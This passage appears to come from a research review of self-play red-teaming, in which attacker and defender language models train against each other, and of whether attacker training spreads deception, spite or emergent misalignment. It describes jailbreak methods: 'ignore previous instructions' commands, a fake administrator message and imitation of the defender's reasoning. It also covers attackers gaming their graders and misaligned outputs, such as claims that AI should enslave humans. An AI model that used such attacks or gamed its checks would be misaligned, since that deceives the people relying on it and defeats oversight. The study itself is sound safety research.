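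The attacker has its own standard for success, rather than simply the reverse of the defender's. On a harmful seed, the defender should steer the user towards safe information, and the attacker wins by getting real compliance. On a benign seed, the defender should comply, and the attacker wins by making it evasive. This removes the attacker's incentive to make the defender produce gibberish, which is neither compliant nor a good evasion. MAGIC, by contrast, keeps the zero-sum reward.

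AdvGame's attacker writes each prompt in a single pass, without querying the defender or searching for improvements. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of test requests against the original Qwen model. PAIR and TAP, two established methods that revise their attacks, succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8%, and GCG, which needs access to the target's weights, succeeded on 61.6%. Against the original Llama model, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 34.4%, a lower rate than any of the other three methods.

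MAGIC also has a safety theorem, which uses a stricter equilibrium than Liu and colleagues did. The defender must give its best reply to every possible request, including those the attacker never sends. The theorem assumes that every request has a safe fallback reply scoring at least 0, and that unsafe replies score below 0. A defender that sometimes gave an unsafe reply could raise its average score on that request by giving the fallback instead, so it would not be giving its best reply. Every reply it might sample is therefore safe. This closes the gap in the earlier theorem, but only by requiring the defender to be optimal on every request. Training improves the defender on the requests the attacker writes, but does not guarantee improvement on others.

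It is less clear how much the defender gains when the attacker keeps learning. AdvGame's Qwen defender failed on 16.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests when trained against a fixed attacker, and on 8.5% when the attacker also trained. MAGIC's results were the opposite, with failure rates of 12.7% for a fixed attacker and 19.8% for the full method. But MAGIC's fixed-attacker defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of needless refusals, while the full method's defender answered 94.5%. The fixed attackers also differed, as AdvGame's had learned only the output format, while MAGIC's had already learned to write attacks from examples. In both methods, an attacker that keeps learning seems to give a better balance between safety and usefulness, but it does not always give the lowest failure rate.

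### How attackers game their reward

An attacker can also earn its reward by exploiting the scoring instead of finding a real weakness in the defender. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can cheat in many ways by editing parts of a task that a real adversary could not change. In the jailbreak tasks, they had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for a superficial change, such as a translation. They also rejected attacks that did not look like a plausible conversation.

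Some loopholes were in the grading programs. In one task the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, but the grading program also counted Chinese characters as violations. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, so the program recorded a failure when the defender answered. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as common tricks among their attacker models, and the attacker from one training run specialised in them. The examples come from several attackers trained during the project, so they don't show how often the finished GPT-Red does this.

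If invalid attacks get a reward of 0, the attacker gains nothing from cheating that the checks catch. But if a valid attack that fails also gets 0, the attacker loses nothing by trying an invalid one that the checks might miss. How well the rule works therefore depends on how much the checks miss. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged the checks highly effective.

AdvGame compared a judge that scores each reply separately with one that compares replies in pairs. With separate scores, the rewards of both models looked better on the training charts, but the defender failed on 30.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, compared with 8.5% under pairwise judging. The benchmark results are directly comparable, although the two judges' scores are not. Paulus and his co-authors take this as evidence that separate scores are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that this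 holds for every judge.

MAGIC's reward formula has a different loophole. It uses the original seed to determine whether the defender should have refused, but has no term requiring the rewritten request to keep the seed's meaning. Suppose both parts of the reward are worth 1. If the attacker keeps a benign seed benign and the defender answers it well, the attacker gets −2. If the attacker turns the seed into an openly harmful request, both models get 0, whether the defender refuses or gives the harmful help. These rounds therefore don't reward the defender for refusing rather than helping.

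TriPlay-RL trains the judge along with the attacker and defender to make it harder to fool. Several outside models vote on whether each reply is unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the judge learns from the majority label. After training, the judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters labeled only 56.2% and 64.3% of a separate test set correctly, while the 14-billion-parameter judge reached 98.2%. Since all three roles start from a model of the same size, the smaller attackers probably learned from unreliable rewards.

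These loopholes also matter for the attacker's disposition. Its developer gave it the task of fooling the defender, but any reward it earns by fooling the grader also reinforces getting around the developer's intentions.

### What this training could do to GPT-Red's disposition

GPT-Red is rewarded for making another model fail, and deception is often the most effective way to do it. Examples include the invented administrator message and an attack that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for conclusions it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker began with crude commands to ignore previous instructions and developed this imitation attack later in training. Some successful attacks don't involve a lie. One of the project's attackers succeeded by asking for a data structure nested so deeply that the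 defender was likely to make a formatting mistake.

The training also rewards GPT-Red for staying within limits. It has to pursue the goal it was given, alter only what the task permits and pass the validity checks. Wallace and colleagues report that its attacks are easy to steer with examples or general guidance. We therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether GPT-Red learned to deceive only as part of an authorised exercise or became more inclined to deceive in general.

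OpenAI mixed in tasks from its standard training so that GPT-Red would stay strong at following instructions, working interactively on code and being honest. The precaution was sensible, but it makes the effect of the attacker role harder to isolate. The honesty tasks may have preserved GPT-5.5's general honesty, or they may have taught GPT-Red to be honest in situations like those tasks without preventing a change elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues do not say what share of training these tasks made up, and they report no version of GPT-Red trained without them.

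Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post reports testing whether GPT-Red is honest, or whether it is hostile when nobody asks it to attack. The published checks of general ability and needless refusals were done on GPT-5.6. A test of GPT-Red could follow the design described earlier, using GPT-5.5 as the baseline and ordinary work unlike the honesty tasks. The comparison copy would train for the same length of time, but only on the standard tasks.

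In some of the smaller methods, the attacker lost its reluctance to attack before the game began. Meta's safety-trained Llama refused to write attacks, so AdvGame used a version with its refusals removed. MAGIC had the same problem and first fine-tuned its attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If such an attacker later behaved badly outside its role, the cause could be either this preparation or the game itself. To separate the two, a test would need to include a copy of the attacker saved after the preparation and before the game.

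Tan and colleagues expect that optimising a model for attack is likely to degrade its safe behaviour, and they give this as a reason why a single model might struggle to play every role. They did not test this expectation. They measured their attackers by success rate and variety, and tested only their defenders for safety and general reasoning.

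## How the two roles affect each other inside shared weights

La Malfa and colleagues argue that training both roles in one set of weights weakens the attacker. They think the model drifts into what they call self-consistency, where it stops writing attacks that it can already resist and the defender no longer faces serious pressure. Wang and colleagues, whose Safety Self-Play also shares weights, describe the same conflict between the roles as a benefit. They expect the zero-sum link to stabilise training and push the model towards both inventive attacks and robust defence.

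### The combined update

La Malfa and colleagues write the update to the shared weights as

E[r · (∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A))]

As before, y_A is the attack, y_D is the reply, π is the model's probability for a text, and r is the defender's reward. For each text, the gradient ∇ is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to adjust the weights to make that text more likely.

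If the defender resists and r is positive, the update makes its reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict in the same weights and leave both roles in "a stagnant middle ground".

They then ask how a step for the defender affects the attacker. Let J_D and J_A be the average rewards of the defender and the attacker, and let η be the size of a training step. If the weights move by η∇J_D, the attacker's average reward changes by approximately

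η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive when the two directions point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that when the directions align, improving the defender also improves the attacker.

As the two averages are defined, their gradients can never align. The game is zero-sum, and both averages cover the same attacks and replies from the same weights, so J_A equals −J_D. The gradients are therefore exact opposites, and their inner product can't be positive. They also sum to zero, so a model trained on both would never change.

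The combined update isn't zero because it uses different gradients, each taken only through the text that its own role wrote:

g_D = E[r · ∇log π(y_D | y_A)]

g_A = −E[r · ∇log π(y_A)]

Self-play works this way in practice. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes an earlier method in which one model plays both sides of a language game. The algorithm holds the defender fixed while it computes the attacker's gradient. Self-RedTeam also updates each role through its own text. The argument about interference therefore makes sense for g_D and g_A, but not for the full gradients of J_D and J_A.

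A model with only two weights shows what sharing then changes. Suppose g_D = (2, 1), g_A = (−1, 1) and η = 0.01. The combined direction is (1, 2), so the roles partly cancel on the first weight and reinforce each other on the second. A step for the defender alone affects the attacker's average reward in two ways:

- The step changes how the model writes attacks, which alters the attacker's reward by 0.01 × (−1 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −0.01.
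- The step also improves the replies, which costs the attacker 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05.

Only the first effect comes from sharing weights. The second would also occur with separate models, because a better defender is harder to beat. If g_A were (1, −1), the first effect would be +0.01, and the attacker would still lose 0.04 overall. So a defender step can leave the attacker worse off even when the two roles' gradients align.

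If both roles take a training step in separate models, with the original numbers, better attacks would raise the attacker's score by 0.02 and better replies would lower it by 0.05, a net loss of 0.03. In shared weights, the two changes shrink to 0.01 and 0.04, so the net loss is still 0.03 even though both roles have improved less. For small steps, the net change is the same in both setups whatever the numbers, which makes the training score a poor way to detect interference. A tester has to run each role against outside opponents.

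The self-consistency argument also relies on reinforcement learning making failed attacks less likely, which has little to do with sharing weights. The same thing happens in a separate attacker, and the method that La Malfa and colleagues propose keeps this part of the update. Moving away from failed attacks is also how an attacker comes to try others. Sharing adds the inner product of g_A and g_D, and we can't determine its size in a real model by algebra.

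### How far the roles already stay apart

The formulas above represent the attacker and defender as the same policy and omit their role prompts, which La Malfa and colleagues mention only in a footnote. In Self-RedTeam, however, the attacker receives instructions to rewrite a request, while the defender receives a user's question. A large network can respond very differently to these two inputs. If the responses depend on mostly different features of the network, the attacker and defender updates will barely interfere with each other.

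Later in the year, two of Self-RedTeam's creators worked with the critics to measure how much the two roles interfere with each other. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model play both roles on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. For each conversation, they computed each role's gradient on the shared weights, then the cosine between the two gradients (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths). A cosine of −1 means the gradients are exactly opposed, and 0 means they don't interfere.

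On harmful prompts, the average cosine between the two roles' updates was −0.010. This corresponds to an angle of 90.6 degrees, where 90 would mean the updates were independent. The cosine was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the conflict is real, but it is small. Cancellation reduced the combined update's squared length by about 0.9%.

When the researchers removed the rewards and made each role's text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059. So the two kinds of writing overlap in the weights, and the opposing rewards turn that overlap into conflict. When they paired the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another, the cosine was about +0.001. They take this as evidence that the conflict is specific to each conversation. It also suggests that the conflict could fade in actual training, because each update sums gradients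 from many conversations, and most attacker-defender pairs in that sum come from different conversations.

The size of the conflict depends on how the algorithm assigns rewards. These researchers also reward progress at each turn of a conversation. When they used only the final verdict, the cosine on harmful prompts was −0.057, nearly six times as large. That figure may be more relevant to Self-RedTeam, which gives a single reward at the end of each round, but it still corresponds to an angle of only 93 degrees. The role prompts, or the difference between writing attacks and answering questions, seem to keep the updates nearly independent in this model. Small conflicts could still add up over hundreds of steps, and a smaller model may have less capacity to keep the roles separate.

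The inner product of the two gradients is symmetric, so a negative value means that a step for the attacker slightly worsens the defender's reply to that attack, and a step for the defender slightly worsens the attack. This measures a narrow effect of attacker training on the defender. Neither gradient covers ordinary work such as negotiating a delivery date, so the measurement doesn't show whether the model has become more hostile in that kind of work.

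### One adapter for each role

The remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose is the pair of separate adapters mentioned earlier, one for each role on a frozen base model. They call the method Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. Where the base model has a matrix of weights W, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + B·A

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 128,000.

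The attacker's update now changes only the attacker's adapter, so the inner product term disappears. The roles still influence each other, because the attacker's output is the defender's training data. For a 14-billion-parameter model, each rank-32 adapter adds about 250 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total, and a full training run took five hours on three GPUs. Separate adapters also let a developer remove the attacker's adapter after training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also uses adapters for both roles, but alternates between training them every ten steps.

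La Malfa and colleagues compared their attackers with Self-RedTeam's on 100 harmful requests, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. In the first two rows, the defender is the original Qwen model. In the last two rows, each method's attacker faces the other method's defender (cross-play).

| Attacker | Defender | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
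| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |

The methods differ by 11 to 17 points, or about 2.5 to 3 standard errors, so the choice of 100 requests is unlikely to explain the gaps. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the cross-play that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, but the attacker also changes between the last two rows, and most of the gap seems to come from that change. Compared with the original model, the Self-RedTeam defender cut its opponent's success by 51% at 3B and 25% at 7B, while the adapter defender cut its own opponent's success by 67% and 33%. The adapter defender did somewhat better, but the comparison rests on counts as low as six.

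Part of the attackers' gap at 3B comes from failing to do the task. According to an analysis that GPT-5.4 wrote for La Malfa and colleagues, the Self-RedTeam attacker often produced advice on improving a prompt instead of a prompt. At 7B it usually wrote a coherent attack, and its weakness was the short, direct wording described earlier.

The two methods differ in more than sharing. Self-RedTeam trains all the weights, while the alternative trains small adapters, and their learning rates differ. The natural control would be a single adapter that plays both roles under the same settings, but La Malfa and colleagues report no such run. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that a version of AdvGame with separate models and a judge that gives numerical scores failed on 22.3% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. That version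 also dropped the zero-sum reward, so the lower failure rate could come from either that change or the separate models.

### Safety results and training collapses

If sharing weights seriously weakened training, separate adapters should also produce safer defenders. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, they did so only for the smallest model. The table gives failure rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and its last column compares the two methods across seven measures of how the models handle harmful requests.

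| Model size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | Adapters on all seven |
| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | Three each, one tie |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | Self-RedTeam on five, adapters on two |

On plainly worded harmful requests from another collection, WildGuardTest, the 14B adapter model failed 2.2% of the time, slightly more than the original model's 1.7%. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart without adapters, which would fit the finding that the gradients were nearly independent in the 35B model. Alternatively, adapters may be harder to tune in larger models, a difficulty La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge.

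At 3B, separating the roles also harmed other abilities less. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with separate adapters. At 14B, neither method reduced accuracy.

These figures make Self-RedTeam look weaker than its own paper does. For the 14B model, Liu and colleagues reported the 37.2% failure rate mentioned earlier, rather than the 66.1% given here. The two papers also report different figures for the original model (74.2% and 84.5%), so they must have used different test conditions. Comparing the methods within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them across the two.

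Some of the adapter runs collapsed. In one 7B run with rank 32, the failure rate on plainly worded harmful requests rose from 2.2% at step 50 to 80.8% at step 100. Over the same steps, the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered fell from 90.4% to 3.2%. These scores probably reflect broken output, because a model that had only become too compliant would still answer harmless questions. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse as an endless row of exclamation marks. Their best 3B model used the same rank and number of steps, and their main 7B results come from a run with rank 16.

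### Attackers that refuse to attack

The clearest sign that a habit can carry over from one role to the other is that some attackers refused to attack. The Llama 3.1 attacker trained by Liu and colleagues refused 25.27% of its tasks, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. The version of Llama whose refusals had been removed before training still refused 7.21%.

Refusing is a bad move for an attacker because a refusal contains nothing harmful for the defender to comply with and, on a harmful seed, fails the faithfulness check. Attackers kept refusing even though the reward discouraged it. Some refusals made little sense, as when one Llama attacker declined to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge.

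Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training can "leak" into the attacker role through the shared weights. But Llama may already have tended to refuse to write attacks before self-play. The same Llama model also refused to attack in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, where the two roles share no weights. We therefore can't tell how much the defender role contributed to the 25.27% refusal rate without knowing Llama's refusal rate as an attacker before self-play, which Liu and colleagues don't give.

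The version without refusals is better evidence. Before self-play, it responded safely to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, and afterwards to 84.6%. The model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests only as the defender, yet it also refused about one task in fourteen as the attacker. Most likely, it learned to refuse as the defender and carried some of that habit into the attacker role. This isn't certain, because the model still had some caution before self-play, when it responded safely to 29% of harmful prompts on XSTest.

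The 25.27% and 7.21% figures come from different starting models, so the drop from one to the other doesn't measure a change during training. Liu and colleagues, however, read it as a sign that training partly corrects the problem.

A comparison of two Llama checkpoints also hints that a general caution may affect both roles. As an attacker, one checkpoint refused tasks that the other completed. As a defender, it also failed on fewer disguised harmful requests (26.2% against 33.2%) and answered fewer benign ones (80.8% against 84.4%). But both gaps are smaller than the usual variation between checkpoints, so the pattern could be due to chance.

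When the two roles share weights, learning to refuse as a defender can make a model refuse as an attacker too, but this hardly happened in Qwen. After self-play, the 14B model responded safely to 98.5% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts as a defender, up from 89.3%, and refused only 0.11% of its tasks as an attacker.

In Llama, the defender's caution carried over to the attacker, but this doesn't show that an attacker's habits carry over to the defender. Developers train models to refuse across a huge range of topics and phrasings, and self-play then rewards refusal on every harmful request the defender sees. Self-play rewards writing attacks only under one distinctive prompt, so the model can more easily tie that behaviour to the prompt. The defender trains under the model's default system prompt, which is closer to ordinary use.

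The refusals don't rule out transfer from attacker to defender either. They persisted even though the attacker's reward discouraged them, so a habit from the attacker role might persist even if the defender's reward discouraged it. Lying or manipulation in ordinary work would face even less training pressure, because neither role's reward covers it. But a hostile habit could transfer only if attacker training created one first.

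## Whether winning at a defender's expense teaches a wish to harm it

An attacker earns its reward when a defender fails, so it might seem that training must teach it to want the defender to fail. Wanting another party's loss for its own sake is spite, and a simple formula separates it from wanting to win. Suppose a player chooses whatever maximises

U = u_own − s · u_other

where u_own is the player's own payoff, u_other is the other player's payoff, and s is the weight the player puts on the other's loss. If s is 0, the player is indifferent to the other side. If s is positive, the player is spiteful and would give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. A negative s means goodwill.

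### Why a zero-sum game can't reveal spite

In a zero-sum game, u_other equals −u_own, so

U = u_own + s · u_own = (1 + s) · u_own

For any s of zero or more, 1 + s is positive, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which move is best. A spiteful player and an indifferent one therefore make the same moves and earn the same reward. Since reinforcement learning changes a model only through the rewards its outputs earn, training on such a game neither selects for spite nor removes it. Training can also leave some goodwill in place, because a player with s = −0.5 still plays to win. A player stops caring who wins only at s = −1, where it values the other side's payoff as much as its own.

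The difference would appear in a choice between the payoffs (3,3) and (2,0), with the player's own payoff first. The first option is worth 3 − 3s to the player and the second is worth 2, so the player takes the second only if s exceeds 1/3, giving up 1 point to reduce the other player's payoff by 3. This choice can't arise in a strictly zero-sum game, where the payoffs would have to be (3,−3) and (2,−2). Hurting the other player in such a game always benefits the player by the same amount, so spite never requires a sacrifice. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that zero-sum games also leave no room for cooperation, because the two players have nothing to gain jointly.

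Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran more than 50,000 trials of 38 games with 25 models. The models behaved alike in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated, so a model's competitive play is a poor guide to how it treats others when cooperation is possible.

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight ordinary models choices in which acting on spite could lower their own payoff. One set of options was (5,7), (4,1), (2,−2) and (−1,−6). By the formula above, a player prefers the first option if s is below 1/6, the second between 1/6 and 2/3, the third between 2/3 and 3/4, and the fourth beyond that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second. This is weak evidence of spite, because a player that merely disliked being behind would also avoid the first option,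 which leaves it behind. Llama 4 Maverick went on to options that greatly reduced its opponent's payoff and also reduced its own. That is stronger evidence, since the second option would already have put it ahead. However, the prompts described a competitive evaluation and stated whether the model was leading, so Llama may have taken a larger lead to be its assigned goal. A tester could offer a model the same choices, without the competitive framing, before and after attacker training.

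### What the two reward designs could reinforce

The main part of Self-RedTeam's reward is zero-sum, so the derivation applies to it. The faithfulness reward is not zero-sum, and it can make a spiteful choice reduce the attacker's own reward. Suppose the attacker gains 1.5 for keeping a benign seed benign and loses 1.5 for making it harmful, with the other amounts set to 1 as before. If it keeps the seed benign and the defender answers well, the attacker gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the defender gets 2. If it makes the seed harmful and the defender deflects the request without refusing, the attacker gets −1.5 and the defender gets 0. Only an attacker with s above 1/2 would prefer the second outcome. Training would discourage that choice because it earns the attacker less, so the faithfulness reward puts some pressure against strong spite, though only in rounds like this one.

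GPT-Red's injection tasks reward the attacker for reaching its goal, not for harming the defender. Suppose one attack steals a key 80% of the time and leaves the defender's job intact, while another steals it 60% of the time and ruins the job. The first attack earns more reward on average, but a sufficiently spiteful attacker would choose the second. Training therefore discourages spite that makes attacks less successful. If both attacks worked equally well, they would earn the same reward, so the reward would not discourage the attacker from ruining the job.

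Both designs reinforce skill, some of which may be general. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that self-play on zero-sum language games improved reasoning on other tasks. Both designs also reinforce deception as a means of winning. They could also reinforce indifference to others, because an attacker that held back out of concern for anyone would earn less reward. But an attacker can earn the full reward in either design without wanting harm for its own sake. Self-RedTeam's zero-sum reward doesn't distinguish an attacker that wants to win from one that wants the defender to lose, while GPT-Red's reward does whenever the two aims call for different attacks.

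### How spite could still arise in training

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, use a broader definition. They call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This includes vengefulness and spite towards a particular group, which a single fixed value of s can't represent. They suggest four ways in which training could produce it:

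- Spite could serve as a commitment device, because others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost.
- Harming others could be a direct proxy for a high score, as in competitive games.
- A model could pick up spite from human behaviour or human preferences.
- Spite could result from some other failure of generalisation.

The second route bears most directly on red-teaming. Macé and colleagues warn that training on many zero-sum games could create pressure towards general spite, since minimising the other side's reward is a direct proxy for winning. This claim is stronger than the derivation supports, because in a two-player zero-sum game, minimising the other's reward works exactly as well as maximising one's own. A network would then learn whichever of the two its earlier training made easier to learn.

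Their example of selection on relative performance is more convincing. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, choosing (3,3) gives a tie and (2,0) gives a win, so this selection favors the spiteful choice. Self-RedTeam doesn't select attackers this way. It compares each attack's reward with the attacker's average, but the other attacks come from separate rounds, so an attack can't lower their scores.

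The commitment route seems unlikely here, because a reputation for spite helps only if the opponent knows about it and gives in as a result. Self-RedTeam's defender receives one request and none of the attacker's reasoning. Macé and colleagues also expect a model to learn goals about other agents' preferences more readily when it can observe those preferences. Self-RedTeam's attacker finishes writing before the defender replies, so it never observes the defender losing within a round. GPT-Red's attacker sees the defender's responses to its drafts, so it has more opportunity to learn such a goal.

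The essay reports no experiments and describes how a misaligned system's goals would depend on its training environment as very unclear. It recommends replacing zero-sum games, where possible, with tasks that train the same abilities without selecting for spite. GPT-Red's goal-based reward is close to this. The essay also calls for clearer criteria for telling spite from justified punishment, which a test for spite would need.

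One reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* replied that the comparison with human evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language models did not have at the time. Self-play red-teaming now provides such a phase. Another reader cited data from 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy (r = 0.74) and with sadism and Machiavellianism (both 0.59). If these traits also go together in models trained on human writing, reinforcing manipulation could strengthen spite even though the reward doesn't require it. That would be a case of the fourth route, but the correlations in people are only a reason to look for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since studied how such generalisation happens, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* names emergent misalignment as one of the year's research themes.

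### Models trained on other competitive tasks

Experiments outside red-teaming give more direct evidence that competition can make a language model less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages under instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members, who commented on the messages and chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

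GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
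| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most only slightly. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches per thousand. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though the audience preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's.

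Winning and dishonesty also did not always rise together. Under the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate against the untrained model stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of training to win.

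Bargaining is a better setting for detecting spite, because both sides can gain from a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a buyer, a seller or both, rewarding it only for its profit. The two sides exchanged messages and price offers, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Training made the model a stronger bargainer but less honest about the prices it would accept. When both roles trained together, the results favoured the seller and the total gains fell. Any deal realises the full available gain, so the total fell because more negotiations ended without a deal.

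A seller can refuse a deal out of spite. Suppose the seller values an item at $1 and the buyer values it at $2. A sale at $1.20 gives the seller a gain of $0.20 and the buyer $0.80, so in the last round the seller would prefer no deal only if s, the weight it puts on reducing the buyer's gain, exceeded 1/4. But a seller indifferent to the buyer's gain might also lose the sale by gambling on a higher price, so lower total gains don't establish spite.

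Some of the dishonesty in these settings occurs without competitive training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five off-the-shelf models when only one side knew both parties' price limits. On a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means fully helpful even against its own interest, the informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. It gained little from this, as the uninformed side usually got the better price.

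*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) found even more dishonesty among models bidding for contracts. With no instruction to deceive, six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-turn sessions. The researchers then let the models review a session and rewrite their own instructions. In the setting that permitted deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made deceptive claims more often. The weights never changed, so removing the new instructions would undo the shift. Any effects of attacker training would be harder to remove when the attacker and defender share weights.

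Rewarding victory doesn't always produce a skilled deceiver. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games such as Werewolf, in which some players hide their roles and mislead the rest. When the reward depended only on whether the model's side won, the average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. Rewards for specific abilities, including steering other players' votes, worked better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a reward that comes only at the end of a long game and depends on many players' choices. Self-RedTeam's attacker gets a score after a single reply, so it gets a much clearer signal about which deceptions work.

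Red-team self-play also differs from the sales and bargaining experiments in its instructions. El and Zou's models misled their audience despite being told to be truthful, whereas a red-team attacker is prompted to mislead another model. The attacker could learn that deception belongs to that assignment, which a model told to sell honestly could not. But attacker training probably reinforces deception more strongly, because an attack on a well-trained defender often needs some deception, while an honest sales pitch can win. El and Zou looked for dishonesty in the same kinds of task they had used for training, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues looked for it in bargaining. Their results are evidence that competition can make a model less honest at the task it trains on, but they don't establish a disposition that extends to unrelated work.

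## How narrow training on harmful acts spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on one narrow harmful task can change its behaviour well outside that task, even without competition. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues first described it in February 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*, after training models to write insecure code. They did not train any model to attack another, but writing attacks is also a narrow task that involves harm, so the conditions that produce the effect matter for attacker models.

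### The insecure-code experiment

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with a simple program, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, while the original model rarely did.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) then asked the trained model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. They report that the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, some praised Nazi ideology, and others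 gave dangerous advice to a user who was only bored. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect. None of the questions asked for harm, so these answers are examples of unprompted hostility.

The training data need not be code, or even harmful. Betley and colleagues also found the effect after training GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, even though the training data did not include those instructions. Other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect even after training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music.

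Stopping training early doesn't seem to solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten training steps and found that the version trained on insecure code began to show more misalignment than a version trained on secure code after about 40 steps. Its misalignment and its skill at the training task then kept rising, so there was no obvious point at which it had fully learned the task without becoming misaligned.

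### The controls that resemble attacker training

Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from the security flaws, not from training on code. Three other comparisons are more informative about attackers.

Models that had learned to accept harmful requests complied when asked for harm but did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models, which mostly refused explicit harmful requests. Willingness to comply with harmful requests and unprompted hostility can therefore occur separately. An attacker that has only become willing to write attacks may be more like the models that accept harmful requests.

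However, a model without refusals may be easier to misalign through later training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice and insecure code. A version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. When they used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. AdvGame's Llama attacker also started without refusals, so the step that made it willing to attack could have made it easier to misalign in later training.

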